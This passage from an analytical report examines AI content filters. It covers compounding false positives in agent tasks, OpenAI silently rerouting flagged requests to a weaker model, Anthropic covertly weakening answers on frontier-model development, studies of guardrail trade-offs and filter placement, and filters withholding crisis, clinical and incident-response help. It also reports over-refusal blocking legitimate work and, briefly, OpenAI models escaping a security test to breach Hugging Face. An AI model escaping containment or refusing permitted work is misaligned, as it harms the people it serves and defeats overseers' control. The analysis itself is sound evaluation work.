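The top row is an illustration. The middle row is closer to the best published figure, since Anthropic's newest research classifiers would have refused 0.05% of live queries, a count that includes any harmful ones. At that rate, a 100-call task has about a 1 in 20 chance of being stopped, which is still a serious nuisance for a company that runs thousands of such tasks.

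These calculations also assume that errors are independent, meaning that a flag on one call doesn't change the chance of a flag on another. In practice, false positives probably cluster. Suppose the average rate is still 0.5%, but all the false flags fall on 1% of tasks, where each call has a 50% chance of being wrongly flagged. The filter then stops nearly all of those tasks and no others, which is about 1% of tasks instead of 39%.

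Suppose the filter scored all 100 calls of every task without stopping any, and flagged 0.5% of calls on average. The share of tasks with at least one flag must then lie between 0.5% and 50%. It is lowest when every flag falls on the same few tasks, and highest when no task receives more than one. If flags were independent and equally likely on every call, the share would be 39%. If only the rate varied from task to task, the share would be lower. Clustering is worse for the people doing the affected tasks, though, because almost everything they try will fail.

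Clustering is likely for several reasons. LatchBio's refusals depended heavily on the subject. An agent usually sends much of the same text with every call, so a file that triggers the filter once may well trigger it again. With OpenAI's account-level checks, one mistake could affect many of a customer's calls.

Refusal rates also depend on the software around the model. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in Pi, a program for running agents, and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Opus 5, however, refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. A per-call rate measured in one program may therefore be badly wrong for another.

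The timing of LatchBio's stops also fits clustering better than chance. If each call carried an independent 0.5% risk of a stop, the median stop in a 100-call task would come at about the 44th call. LatchBio's median was four commands. The comparison is rough because LatchBio's tasks may have been much shorter than 100 calls, but one would expect early stops if the filter reacted to the data soon after the model opened it.

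Compounding reduces usefulness but doesn't affect the subtraction argument. Fallback can limit this loss by letting a flagged task continue, and LatchBio recommended enabling it for this reason. Customers who use Claude through its API have to set up fallback themselves.

### A weaker model takes over

OpenAI rerouted requests that its checks flagged as suspicious from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. In *Cyber Safety*, it warned that these checks might occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In February 2026, some users said this had happened to them.

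*Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, contains the most specific report. On the afternoon of 12 February, a paying Codex user noticed that the service had become much slower and felt different. The user switched on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had written a response. A later comment appears to describe the rerouting returning even after the user had verified their identity, the step OpenAI had offered for regaining access.

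The log entry is good evidence that another model answered. It doesn't show why, and the user didn't describe the work, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI's system made a mistake or reacted to something that really looked like hacking.

The claim that the rerouting was a mistake comes from a Hacker News commenter, connorshinn, who wrote in a discussion started by usefulposter that a bug had caused OpenAI to flag some users wrongly, and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. connorshinn gave no source and no sign of working at OpenAI. OpenAI's own page describes the rerouting system but doesn't mention a bug or say how many people it affected. There is therefore good evidence that rerouting happened, but only weak evidence that it was done wrongly.

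The lack of notice is better documented. According to OpenAI's page, only the latest test version of its command-line program notified users of rerouting, and other versions would follow within days. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" and quoted a message, apparently from OpenAI, promising notices throughout Codex. So for a short time, many users had no easy way to learn that their model had changed.

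Rerouting violates the condition that the filter only hides answers. It probably didn't increase harmful exposure in this case, because GPT-5.2 was weaker at hacking. But users got lower-quality answers. The usefulness measure can miss this, because it counts a relevant, harmless answer from GPT-5.2 the same as a better one from GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Answers weakened in secret

Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with limits that it hid from users. The limits applied to requests about developing frontier language models, the most advanced ones. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes examples of such requests from the system card, Anthropic's description of the model and its safeguards. Two examples are building systems to train a model across many machines and designing chips for machine learning.

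When the safeguards caught such a request, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic reduced how well it did so. The system card named three kinds of method:

- *Prompt modification* changes the text the model receives.
- *Steering vectors* are adjustments to the model's internal activations that push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* retrains a small part of the model, or a small addition to it.

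Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million. That figure includes both harmless and harmful requests. It is also an average across all users, so an engineer who builds training systems would have run into the limits much more often.

Anthropic defended both the safeguard and its secrecy. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban technically would avoid helping those most willing to break it. In a statement that frb shared in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic's developer account explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden one could target requests more narrowly, so it could launch quickly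 with very few false positives.

Secrecy has a real advantage, because an attacker who sees each block can keep rewording a request until one version gets through. But honest users need the same information to notice a mistake. A programmer whose request is visibly blocked loses some time but can try something else, while one who receives a deliberately poor answer may build on it. Once people know that the company does this, they have reason to doubt its good answers too. Secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking whether false positives really were rare.

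The Codex user found the name of another model in a log. But Fable 5 didn't fall back to another model for these requests, so the same check would presumably have shown nothing unusual.

Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days of the launch. It apologised, telling Fortune that "we made the wrong tradeoff", and said that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Claude Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of restriction altogether. Anthropic has since extended the restriction to Opus 5.5, where similar classifiers send flagged requests to Opus 5 with a notice.

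Hidden weakening undermines the subtraction argument more than any other mechanism does, because it changes the answer itself. That doesn't prove that harm increased. Anthropic meant to make the model less helpful in one field, and neither Fortune nor Willison describes a dangerous answer as a result. But anyone who wants to show that these limits were safe would have to test the altered answers, because the proof no longer covers them.

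### Is the damage inevitable?

The critics' broadest claim is that every gain in safety makes a system worse in some other way. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) set out to test the hypothesis that any attempt to reduce the amount of harmful material that gets through will necessarily lower the quality of answers, block more harmless material or add delay. It concluded that making a system safer with guardrails "inevitably" involves such a trade-off.

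The team compared 22 filter set-ups. Ten were commercial or openly available filters, including those from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. The other twelve used a general language model as the filter, pairing each of four models with three sets of instructions: a short set, a detailed set, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The team used ten test sets, five containing attacks and five containing ordinary requests or harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

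The scores are *F1 scores*, which combine false positives and false negatives into one number, with 1 as a perfect result. A low score on a harmless set means many false positives, and a low score on an attack set means many missed attacks. This is a selection:

| Filter | Harmless but suspicious-looking (PHTest) | Ordinary requests (Awesome) | Attacks (SAGE) | Advanced jailbreaks | Seconds per check, harmless sets |
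|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.068 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.922 | 0.994 | 0.197 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.835 | 0.706 | 0.259 |
| Guardrails AI | 0.917 | 0.777 | 0.600 | 0.662 | 0.357 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.904 | 0.986 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed instructions | 0.957 | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.915 | 0.421 |

Azure and Bedrock show the trade-off most clearly. Azure flagged hardly any requests in four of the five harmless sets but missed nearly every attack in two of the attack sets. Bedrock caught most attacks but scored only 0.112 on one set of ordinary requests. If all of those requests were harmless, as the set's description suggests, Bedrock let through only about 6% of them. Many of them ask the model to play a role, which is also a common jailbreak technique, so this may be another case of misleading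 wording. The same calculation suggests that Azure wrongly flagged about a third of the requests in the fifth harmless set, which the team adapted from a jailbreak-detection dataset.

The best evidence for a trade-off comes from changing the instructions while keeping the model the same. When GPT-4o received detailed instructions instead of short ones, its scores rose on all five attack sets and fell on all five harmless sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large showed the same pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved on every attack set but lost little on the harmless sets, where none of its scores fell by more than 0.006.

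Comparisons between filters are evidence against the word "inevitably" in the hypothesis. Enkrypt AI's filter beat Guardrails AI's on all ten test sets and was about seven times as fast, so a customer who switched to it would gain on every measure in the results. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI and built some of the tests, so this example warrants some caution. A comparison without that conflict of interest supports the same conclusion. Gemini 2.0 Flash with detailed instructions matched or beat OpenAI's Moderation tool on all ten sets, although it took up to about a third of a second longer per check. That delay counts as a drawback under the hypothesis, but many customers would barely notice it.

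More reasoning didn't always improve safety either. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made it more than three times slower than giving it detailed instructions alone, and it gave weaker protection on four of the five attack sets.

The study also leaves part of its hypothesis untested. Kumar and colleagues define a measure of how much a filter lowers the quality of answers, but their results tables report only F1 scores and delay. Their results show that none of these filters was best at everything in early 2025, which is much weaker than showing that no filter ever could be.

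The trade-off holds for a vendor that keeps the same classifier and only moves its threshold. A new classifier can reduce both kinds of error, as Anthropic's second generation appears to have done. A vendor can therefore defend a strict threshold as the best it can do with its present classifier, but it can't claim that safety will always require the resulting false positives.

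## How much useful work filters cost, and whether their position matters

A vendor can apply an imperfect classifier to the user's request (input filtering), the model's answer (output filtering), or both. In July 2026, Hu and colleagues compared these three options using Microsoft's own filter. Output filtering blocked about one useful answer in eleven, while input filtering blocked about half. Most of the useful answers lost to input filtering were safe responses to harmful requests, so the gap is much smaller for harmless questions.

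### How the study worked

The main test used 1,250 English conversations, each with one prompt and one answer. Trained annotators wrote the prompts to cover Azure's four harm categories at all four severity levels. The team sent each prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, with filtering switched off and no standing instructions. Annotators then rated the severity of every prompt and answer, and the relevance of every answer. Two people independently labelled 571 of the conversations and settled disagreements with two other reviewers.

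A text counted as harmful if annotators rated it medium or high in any category. By that rule, 618 of the 1,250 prompts were harmful, but only 46 of the answers were.

Hu and colleagues then ran Azure's filter on the stored prompts and answers at the medium threshold and worked out what a user would have seen with the filter in each position. The answers were the same for every position, so any difference comes from the filter.

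| Filter position | Usefulness | Harmful exposure | Requests blocked | Harmful answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare model) | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0 | 46 |
| Output only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 120 | 30 |
| Input only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 622 | 16 |
| Both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 651 | 12 |

The gap in usefulness between output and input filtering is 38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 35 to 41, so sampling error can't explain it.

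The output filter stopped 16 harmful answers but hid 104 useful ones, or 6.5 for each harmful one stopped. The input filter stopped 30 harmful answers but lost 577 useful ones, or about 19 for each. Adding the input filter to the output filter would stop another 18 harmful answers and lose another 498 useful ones, or about 28 for each.

Microsoft's default, which checks both requests and answers at medium severity, therefore lost the most useful answers of the three. But a customer who already filters requests would lose little by adding the output check, which hid 25 more useful answers and stopped 4 more harmful ones.

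The output filter was also inaccurate. It checked all 46 harmful answers but missed 30 of them. Of the 120 answers it blocked, annotators considered 104 harmless and relevant.

A companion paper on the same conversations, *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), suggests that answers are harder to classify than prompts. In it, GPT-5 graded the texts using Azure's public definitions, with low severity also counted as harmful. GPT-5 caught 92% of the harmful prompts but only 48% of the harmful answers. Of the answers it flagged, 23% were actually harmful, compared with 82% of the flagged prompts. Nearly half of its errors on answers involved educational or explanatory text, and most of the others came from reacting to individual words. A filter working from the same definitions could easily have the same trouble, although GPT-5 is not the Azure filter.

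### Why checking requests costs so much

The input filter caught 94% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 41 of the 632 harmless ones. Those mistakes account for at most 41 of the 577 lost answers, so at least 536 were replies to prompts that the filter had flagged correctly.

Without a filter, the model gave harmless answers to 94% of the harmful prompts. Some of these were helpful refusals, which count as useful, but an input filter replaces them with an error message.

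A user who types a slur loses very little by getting an error message instead of a tactful refusal, but a user who writes about suicide loses a lot by getting one instead of a considerate reply. The usefulness measure counts these losses equally, so the 46-point drop doesn't measure lost work.

For harmless prompts, the position of the filter matters much less:

| Filter position | Harmless prompts blocked, out of 632 |
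|---|---|
| Output only | 26 (4.1%) |
| Input only | 41 (6.5%) |
| Both | 65 (10.3%) |

The two checks also make mostly different mistakes. Only 2 harmless prompts triggered both, so a customer who runs both gets nearly the sum of their false alarms.

An input filter also can't catch a harmful answer to a harmless prompt, and 9 of the 46 harmful answers came from such prompts. One prompt stated that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument from early modern Europe. GPT-4's answer confirmed this and described how the device crushed fingers. Annotators rated the answer as medium-severity violence under Microsoft's definitions.

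### Choosing a position for a given level of risk

Hu and colleagues don't recommend one position for everyone. They suggest that a deployer first decide how much harmful exposure to accept, then choose the most useful option that stays under that ceiling. On the main test, this gives:

- Output filtering, for a ceiling of 2.40% or more.
- Input filtering, for a ceiling from 1.28% up to just under 2.40%.
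- Both, for a ceiling from 0.96% up to just under 1.28%.
- None of the three, for a ceiling below 0.96%.

By the same rule, a deployer who accepted 3.68% would not need a filter, though the study uses the bare model only as a reference point. The boundaries are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for output filtering's exposure is 1.69% to 3.41%, so a deployer with a ceiling of 2.5% couldn't be confident of staying under it.

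These ceilings also don't apply directly to a real service, because about half of the test prompts were harmful, far more than in ordinary traffic. A real service would show harmful answers much less often with the filter in any position. A deployer can use the same method but needs exposure figures from its own traffic.

The order of usefulness was the same at all three severity thresholds. The table below gives usefulness, followed by the number of harmful answers shown. The counts for the low and high thresholds come from the study's published percentages, and the definition of a harmful answer changes with the threshold.

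| Threshold | No filter | Output only | Input only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.5%, 141 | 53.1%, 46 | 29.8%, 46 | 27.4%, 27 |
| Medium | 94.0%, 46 | 85.7%, 30 | 47.8%, 16 | 45.8%, 12 |
| High | 97.1%, 7 | 95.4%, 7 | 72.2%, 5 | 71.6%, 5 |

At the low threshold, input filtering has no advantage over output filtering, because it lets through as many harmful answers and far fewer useful ones. At the high threshold, output filtering hid only 22 useful answers on this test, but it caught none of the seven high-severity ones. Seven is a small sample, but a customer who loosens the output filter should check that it still catches some harmful answers.

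### ToxicChat and live traffic

The second test used 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset of real conversations between people and AI systems. GPT-5 wrote new answers, a public classifier called T5 acted as the filter, and other language models graded the results.

| Filter position | Usefulness | Harmful exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None (bare model) | 95.79% | 1.33% |
| Output only | 92.55% | 0.62% |
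| Input only | 84.31% | 0.28% |
| Both | 83.20% | 0.19% |

The order is the same, with ceilings at 0.62%, 0.28% and 0.19%. Input filtering cut usefulness by 11 points here, compared with 46 in the main test, probably mainly because human labellers had marked only 13% of these prompts as toxic. About half of the prompts came from data used to train T5, but leaving them out didn't change the order.

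The general pattern in these results is more reliable than the exact rates, because the team checked its harm grader against human labels for prompts but not for answers.

Hu and colleagues also replayed two days of production traffic, 150,454 inputs in all, to compare both checks with output filtering alone. The published rates work out to roughly these counts:

| | Both | Output only |
|---|---|---|
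| Requests blocked | 224 | 172 |
| Blocked requests with a harmless prompt | 178 | 140 |
| Harmful answers shown | 118 | 120 |

Without the input check, the filter would have blocked 38 fewer harmless requests over the two days, and users would have seen about two more harmful answers. With both checks on, it wrongly blocked only about one request in 845. But around four in five of its blocks were mistakes, as expected when harmful requests are rare.

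Privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the conversations, so an automatic grader assigned all the harm labels. A difference of two harmful answers is too small to trust with only automatic labels. The replay also had no relevance labels, so it can't measure usefulness.

### When the model rarely refuses

Output filtering did well in these tests partly because the models handled most harmful requests safely. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a small language model that did not handle most of them safely, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a filter called Jev that estimates the probability that a text is harmful.

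Without the filter, the model answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts, or 73%. With Jev as an input filter, it answered 17, or 2.4%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3 to 27 out of 250. This is a much better tradeoff than in the Microsoft and Goodfire study.

The two studies measure different things. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted any answer to a harmful prompt as a failure, but one of them read 40 of these answers and found that 6 were safe. They also gave the model no credit for a helpful refusal, so their results leave out most of what input filtering lost in the other study. Their harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set designed to provoke mistaken refusals, so ordinary users would probably see fewer than 27 in 250.

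Their tests of output filtering were less encouraging. In one setup, Jev also checked answers to prompts that it had found neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. The extra check blocked 7 answers to harmful prompts and 6 to harmless ones. When the researchers chose thresholds on part of the data and tested them on the rest, the best policy used no output check.

An input filter therefore adds most when the model is bad at refusing. Newer models also differ in how well they refuse. Hu, Wei and Atluri gave six models the same 600 public prompts and used an automatic grader to judge the answers. The share of harmful prompts that drew a less severe answer ranged from 79% for grok-4 to 93% for gpt-oss-120b, so a deployer should test the filter with the model it will use.

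### Rewriting flagged answers

Hu and colleagues tried eleven versions of their rewriting stage and chose one. The stage replaces flagged answers instead of blocking them.

1. When the output filter flags an answer, small probes that read a language model's internal activations sort the request. One decides whether to attempt a safe rewrite or write a refusal that addresses the request. Others identify the subject.
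2. The system uses those results and the filter's harm category to pick a set of instructions, and Qwen3-4B, a small language model, writes a replacement. The team had tuned the instructions beforehand with an automatic method that rewarded replacements for passing the filter and staying relevant.
3. The same filter checks the replacement once and blocks it if it still looks harmful.

In the main test, the filter flagged 120 answers, and 117 of their replacements passed. Annotators judged all 117 harmless and relevant, so usefulness rose from 85.68% with blocking to 95.04% with rewriting. That is slightly above the unfiltered model's 94.00%, because rewriting turned at least 13 harmful answers into useful ones.

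But much of this gain consists of refusals. Of the 120 flagged answers, the probes marked 83 to be replaced by a refusal and 37 to be rewritten. Only 16 of the original answers were harmful, so at least 67 of the 83 marked for refusal were harmless and relevant.

In one case, the prompt included the claim that Hindus were less successful because they were less intelligent. The model's answer called this a stereotype without scientific support and explained what does affect success, such as access to education. The filter flagged that answer anyway. A much shorter refusal replaced it, citing a policy against harmful stereotypes and suggesting looking at evidence on education and jobs. Both versions received the top relevance score.

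If the 83 refusals counted as lost answers, usefulness would be at most 88.6%, about three points higher than with blocking. This count is harsh, because a refusal that suggests an alternative is better than an error message, but it shows roughly how much the measured usefulness depends on the scoring.

The team also reviewed 109 replacements and found that they had lost detail. Refusals averaged 61 words, compared with 326 for the answers they replaced. Replacements that still answered the user averaged 248 words, compared with 382 for the originals. In conversations related to self-harm, some replacements left out crisis information that the original answer had included.

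On ToxicChat, rewriting raised usefulness from 92.55% to 95.99%, but 28 of the 230 replacements still failed the second check. Another language model judged that 31 of the 146 answers sent for rewriting had in effect become refusals.

Results from a separate rewriting system also suggest that it is easier to get a rewrite past a safety checker than to keep it informative. In *PolicyMem* (2026), an automatic assessor accepted 99.1% of flagged answers as safe after one rewrite and at least 99.9% within three, but the success rate on a combined measure of safety, information kept and helpfulness was only about 77%.

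### Why equal counts don't prove equal safety

Users saw the same 30 harmful answers whether the system blocked or rewrote what it flagged, because the filter had missed all 30. Rewriting can add harm only if a replacement is itself harmful, and annotators found no harmful ones among 117 replacements.

A sample of 117 replacements can easily miss a small risk. If 2.5% of replacements were harmful, a sample that size would contain no harmful ones about one time in twenty. With a 2.5% rate, rewriting would raise harmful exposure on this test from 2.40% to about 2.63%.

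To show that the two options are equally safe, Hu and colleagues would have had to decide in advance how large a difference was acceptable, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. They acknowledge that they didn't do this. Their paired test found no difference, but it would give the same result for any sample in which no outcome changed, even a sample of ten conversations.

Some versions also seem to carry a little risk. Automatic graders found between 30 and 32 harmful answers across the eleven versions, but these differences are too small to rank them.

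### Where the results may not apply

The main test used only single exchanges in English, so its results may not hold in other languages or in longer conversations, where a user can rephrase a blocked request or approach a harmful subject gradually.

Four of the eight authors work for Microsoft, which makes the filter, and the other four for Goodfire. The results on position are unflattering to Microsoft, since its default lost the most useful answers and its output filter missed 30 of 46 harmful ones. The authors' interests are a bigger concern for the rewriting results, because the chosen rewriting system relies on probes that see inside models, and Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the company's mission as developing techniques to do this. Outsiders can't check the main test because Microsoft won't release the conversations, but they can recalculate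 the ToxicChat results from published outputs and labels.

The study also used the same filter for requests and answers. Both Azure's filter and T5 suit short texts like prompts, but the median answer in the main test was about ten times as long as the median prompt. A filter built for answers might catch more harmful ones and hide fewer useful ones. *Safe responses matter* (2026) proposes such a filter for models that also handle images. It uses several classifiers that vote on whether to show the answer, based on the model's internal activations.

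Output filtering can also slow a service down. According to *FreoStream* (2026), checking an answer usually requires either the complete text or an extra reasoning step. A service that normally displays answers word by word must then hold the text back or judge it from an unfinished passage. Rewriting added an average of 0.47 seconds per flagged answer in the main test, not counting the time for the original answer and both filter checks. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the full delay for any filter position.

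They didn't test agents either. An agent may send an email or delete a file before it writes the answer that an output filter would check. Output filtering alone can't prevent that, so a deployer would also need to check the request or each action the agent proposes.

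## Whether filters can make safety outcomes worse

The subtraction argument treats every blank response as harmless, so it leaves out any harm a filter causes by withholding help. In documented cases, users lost crisis information, analysis of clinical notes, and help during a cyberattack, though in the cyberattack the refusals may have come from the models themselves. There is good evidence that users lost this help, but much weaker evidence that anyone was harmed as a result.

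A count of missing hotline numbers is a measured outcome. The claim that a missing number could leave someone in danger is a plausible hypothesis until someone tests it. One user's story of a refusal shows that refusals can happen, but not how often.

### Giving a blank its own harm score

To include the harm of withholding, let h be the amount of harm an answer does if the user sees it, and let d be the amount of harm done by hiding it. As before, s is 1 for a shown answer and 0 for a hidden one. Average harm with a block-only filter is then

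$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[h_i s_i + d_i(1-s_i)\bigr]$$

The bare model's average harm is still the sum of h divided by N, so the filter makes things worse overall when

$$\sum_{\text{hidden}} d_i > \sum_{\text{hidden}} h_i$$

In the main test by Hu and colleagues, the output filter blocked 16 harmful answers and 104 useful ones. It would do more harm than good if blocking a useful answer did, on average, more than about 15% as much harm as a harmful answer would have done (16 ÷ 104). The input filter prevented 30 harmful answers and 577 useful ones, so its threshold is about 5%.

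Losing most of the hidden answers probably did almost no harm, since many were polite refusals. If only one in 100 lost answers mattered, the output filter would make things worse only if each of those losses did more than about 15 times as much harm as a typical harmful answer. For the input filter, the threshold would be about 5 times. Hu and colleagues didn't measure d, and half of their test prompts were harmful, so these thresholds only illustrate the calculation. But they show why a few serious losses, such as a missing crisis hotline number, matter more than the total number of blocks.

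### Crisis information lost in rewriting

In the clearest example of a filter making safety outcomes worse, a rewriting stage that Hu and colleagues built removed hotline or other crisis information from some answers in conversations related to self-harm. Nobody can calculate the rate of these removals, because the team's records don't show how many of the replacements it reviewed came from such conversations.

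The study's main scores missed it, because a reply can be harmless and relevant without a hotline number.

The way Hu and colleagues tuned the rewriter may explain the omissions. For the public version of the system, they scored candidate instructions by whether the rewrites passed the filter (60% of the score), stayed relevant (30%) and were harmless according to a separate check (10%). The score didn't specifically reward keeping crisis information. The rewriter also tended to remove or generalise details that triggered the filter, and crisis information often appears next to words like "suicide". The team didn't test this explanation.

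Blocking the answer would also have removed the crisis information, and blocking the request can do the same. Microsoft rates a suicidal wish as medium severity, so Azure's default input filter should stop a message that expresses one before the model can reply. The customer's program then receives an error and can show the person whatever its developer chose.

A simple fix may be to show a local crisis line whenever Azure's filter blocks text for self-harm, since the error can include the category that caused the block. A developer could also add the crisis line to rewritten answers. Hu and colleagues recommend protecting support information on sensitive subjects but didn't test a way to do it.

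### What chatbots say about suicide without a block

A missing hotline number can be blamed on the filter only if the model would have given one without it. *The Goldilocks Zone*, a study published in January 2025, shows why testers should check this. Its researchers put 30 suicide-related queries to each of five AI tools and tallied the responses.

| Tool | Policy-violation notice | Supportive content | Hotline number | Harmful content |
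|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 11 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Institutional GPT-4 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 26 | 7 | 8 |
| Google Gemini | 0 | 6 | 29 | 0 |

The violation notices rarely, if ever, replaced the supportive reply. All 11 of GPT-4's flagged answers contained supportive content, as did at least 16 of ChatGPT's 17. The notices don't explain the missing hotline numbers, because the institutional version of GPT-4 showed no notices and gave no numbers either.

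None of the 28 notices appeared with a harmful answer. All the harmful content came from Copilot, mostly through links, and Copilot showed no notices. The notices may still have been correct, since they may have referred to the query, and some queries asked about methods of suicide.

Telling a suicidal person that they have broken a rule could plausibly discourage them from asking for help again. To test this, researchers would have to compare what people do after receiving the same answer with and without a notice, rather than count notices.

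Gemini gave a hotline number in 29 answers but supportive content in only 6, so a tester should score the two separately. The rates are out of date because companies have since replaced or updated these tools.

### An added layer can also restore safety

Anthropic reported regressions in how Claude Fable 5 handled conversations about self-harm, and said that adding a *system prompt* (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) largely fixed them. This is evidence that a layer added around a model can make its answers safer.

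A system prompt, however, can lead the model to write a better answer, with a crisis number or a question about the person's safety, while a block can only remove the answer. The result therefore supports adding good instructions more than adding filters. It is also Anthropic's assessment of its own repair, and "largely" implies that some of the problem remained.

Like a system prompt, rewriting can add something the first answer lacked, but it can also remove something important, as in the omissions that Hu and colleagues found. The result depends largely on whether the rewriter's instructions specify what to keep.

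### Health questions and clinical records

Before Anthropic's August 2026 classifier update, everyday health questions to Fable 5, such as what a symptom or a lab result meant, could trigger a fallback to a weaker model. This would cause harm only if the weaker model gave a worse answer to that question and the user acted on it and ended up worse off.

Anthropic provides limited support for the first step. It describes the fallback model, by then Opus 5, as capable but less skilled in biology than Fable 5. However, the company was worried about the gap on highly complex biological tasks, and Fable 5 outperformed experts on some of these. Explaining an ordinary blood test is much easier, so the two models' answers may differ little. Anthropic describes no case of harm to a user in its post, but a product announcement would be unlikely to include one.

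A direct test would be to collect health questions that triggered a fallback, have both models answer them, and ask doctors to grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the weaker model missed urgent symptoms more often, the difference would be a measured loss of safety.

Outright blocks on clinical text are easier to count. *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* (2024) used GPT-4 on Azure to look for mentions of imprisonment in 200 emergency-department notes. Azure's content filter prevented a usable answer for three notes, or 1.5%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 4.3%.

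The researchers left those three notes out, which created a small gap in the study's data. If a hospital relied on such a system for patient care, the patients affected would probably not be a random group. A filter for violence and self-harm is most likely to block notes about patients who have been attacked or have injured themselves, and those notes may contain what a doctor most needs to know.

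*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (2026) reports the same kind of block in another hospital project, where the default moderation on the GPT-4 service rejected prompts containing language it classed as violent. A discharge summary, which records a patient's hospital stay, has to mention violence if the patient was injured in an assault.

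The project team solved the problem with a custom moderation configuration. This is good evidence that the default setting was unsuitable for hospital records and that customers can sometimes fix such problems. The danger is greatest when nobody notices that the filter has blocked a record. If software summarises most patients' notes but skips those that trigger the filter without warning, staff may assume there was nothing to summarise.

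### Refusing to help defenders during an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what happened when its staff turned to AI for help.

1. To work out what the attacker had done, the team sent its logs to leading commercial models. The logs contained real attack commands and code for exploiting vulnerabilities.
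2. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests. According to Hugging Face, the safeguards couldn't tell a person responding to an attack from an attacker.
3. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. With it, the team analysed more than 17,000 recorded events.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and quoted Hugging Face's later report that they "refused a large part of that work". Neither account shows whether an external filter stopped the requests or the models refused because of their training. If it was their training, switching off the filter would not have helped.

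It's also unclear how much the refusals delayed Hugging Face. The company says that AI analysis let it finish in hours what would usually take days, so a company without another model could have lost days while an intruder still had its passwords. Hugging Face did have another model, and OpenAI says that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with open-source models when the two companies made contact. The refusals are well documented and could plausibly lead to harm, but no one has measured any damage from the delay.

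Hugging Face's account shows that an effective defence would probably have been slower without switching models, since people can read logs without AI. Some accounts of the incident overstate this evidence. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), for example, states that an effective defence would have been impossible without the switch.

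In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that during an attack, defenders need to examine malicious code without their tools refusing or their accounts being flagged. His company's business depends on open models, so he gains if customers agree. But Hugging Face also said the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model that can run on their own machines.

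According to Help Net Security, OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards for the test, so in this case the restrictions slowed only the defenders. But other attackers do use commercial models, and they might want the same analysis to learn why an attack failed. In the debate that followed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders, open access could easily help attackers more.

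Verifying users may be better than loosening the filter for everyone. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has a "Defense Access" level that adjusts the safeguards for incident response and malware analysis, among other work. Individuals, including independent researchers, can apply. A company would need to get approved before it is attacked, though, because it can't wait for an application to be processed once an intruder is inside.

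Minor refusals are easier to find, but they are weaker evidence that filters make safety outcomes worse. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code about new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the question. Helton was looking for interesting patterns rather than responding to an attack, so the anecdote shows that the filter was a nuisance, not that it reduced safety.

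### Whether some groups lose more than others

If a filter makes more mistakes on text about certain groups, people in those groups are more likely to be blocked when they ask for medical help or report abuse.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available guardrail models: Meta's Llama-Guard, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Each model judged whether web sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin were safe. The main comparison used 72,659 sentences already flagged by at least one of four other filters, which normally remove unwanted text before a company trains a model.

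The last column shows how often one of those four filters, a simple list of sexual terms, flagged the same sentences.

| Sentence mentions | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard | List of sexual terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% | 48.5% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% | 76.8% |
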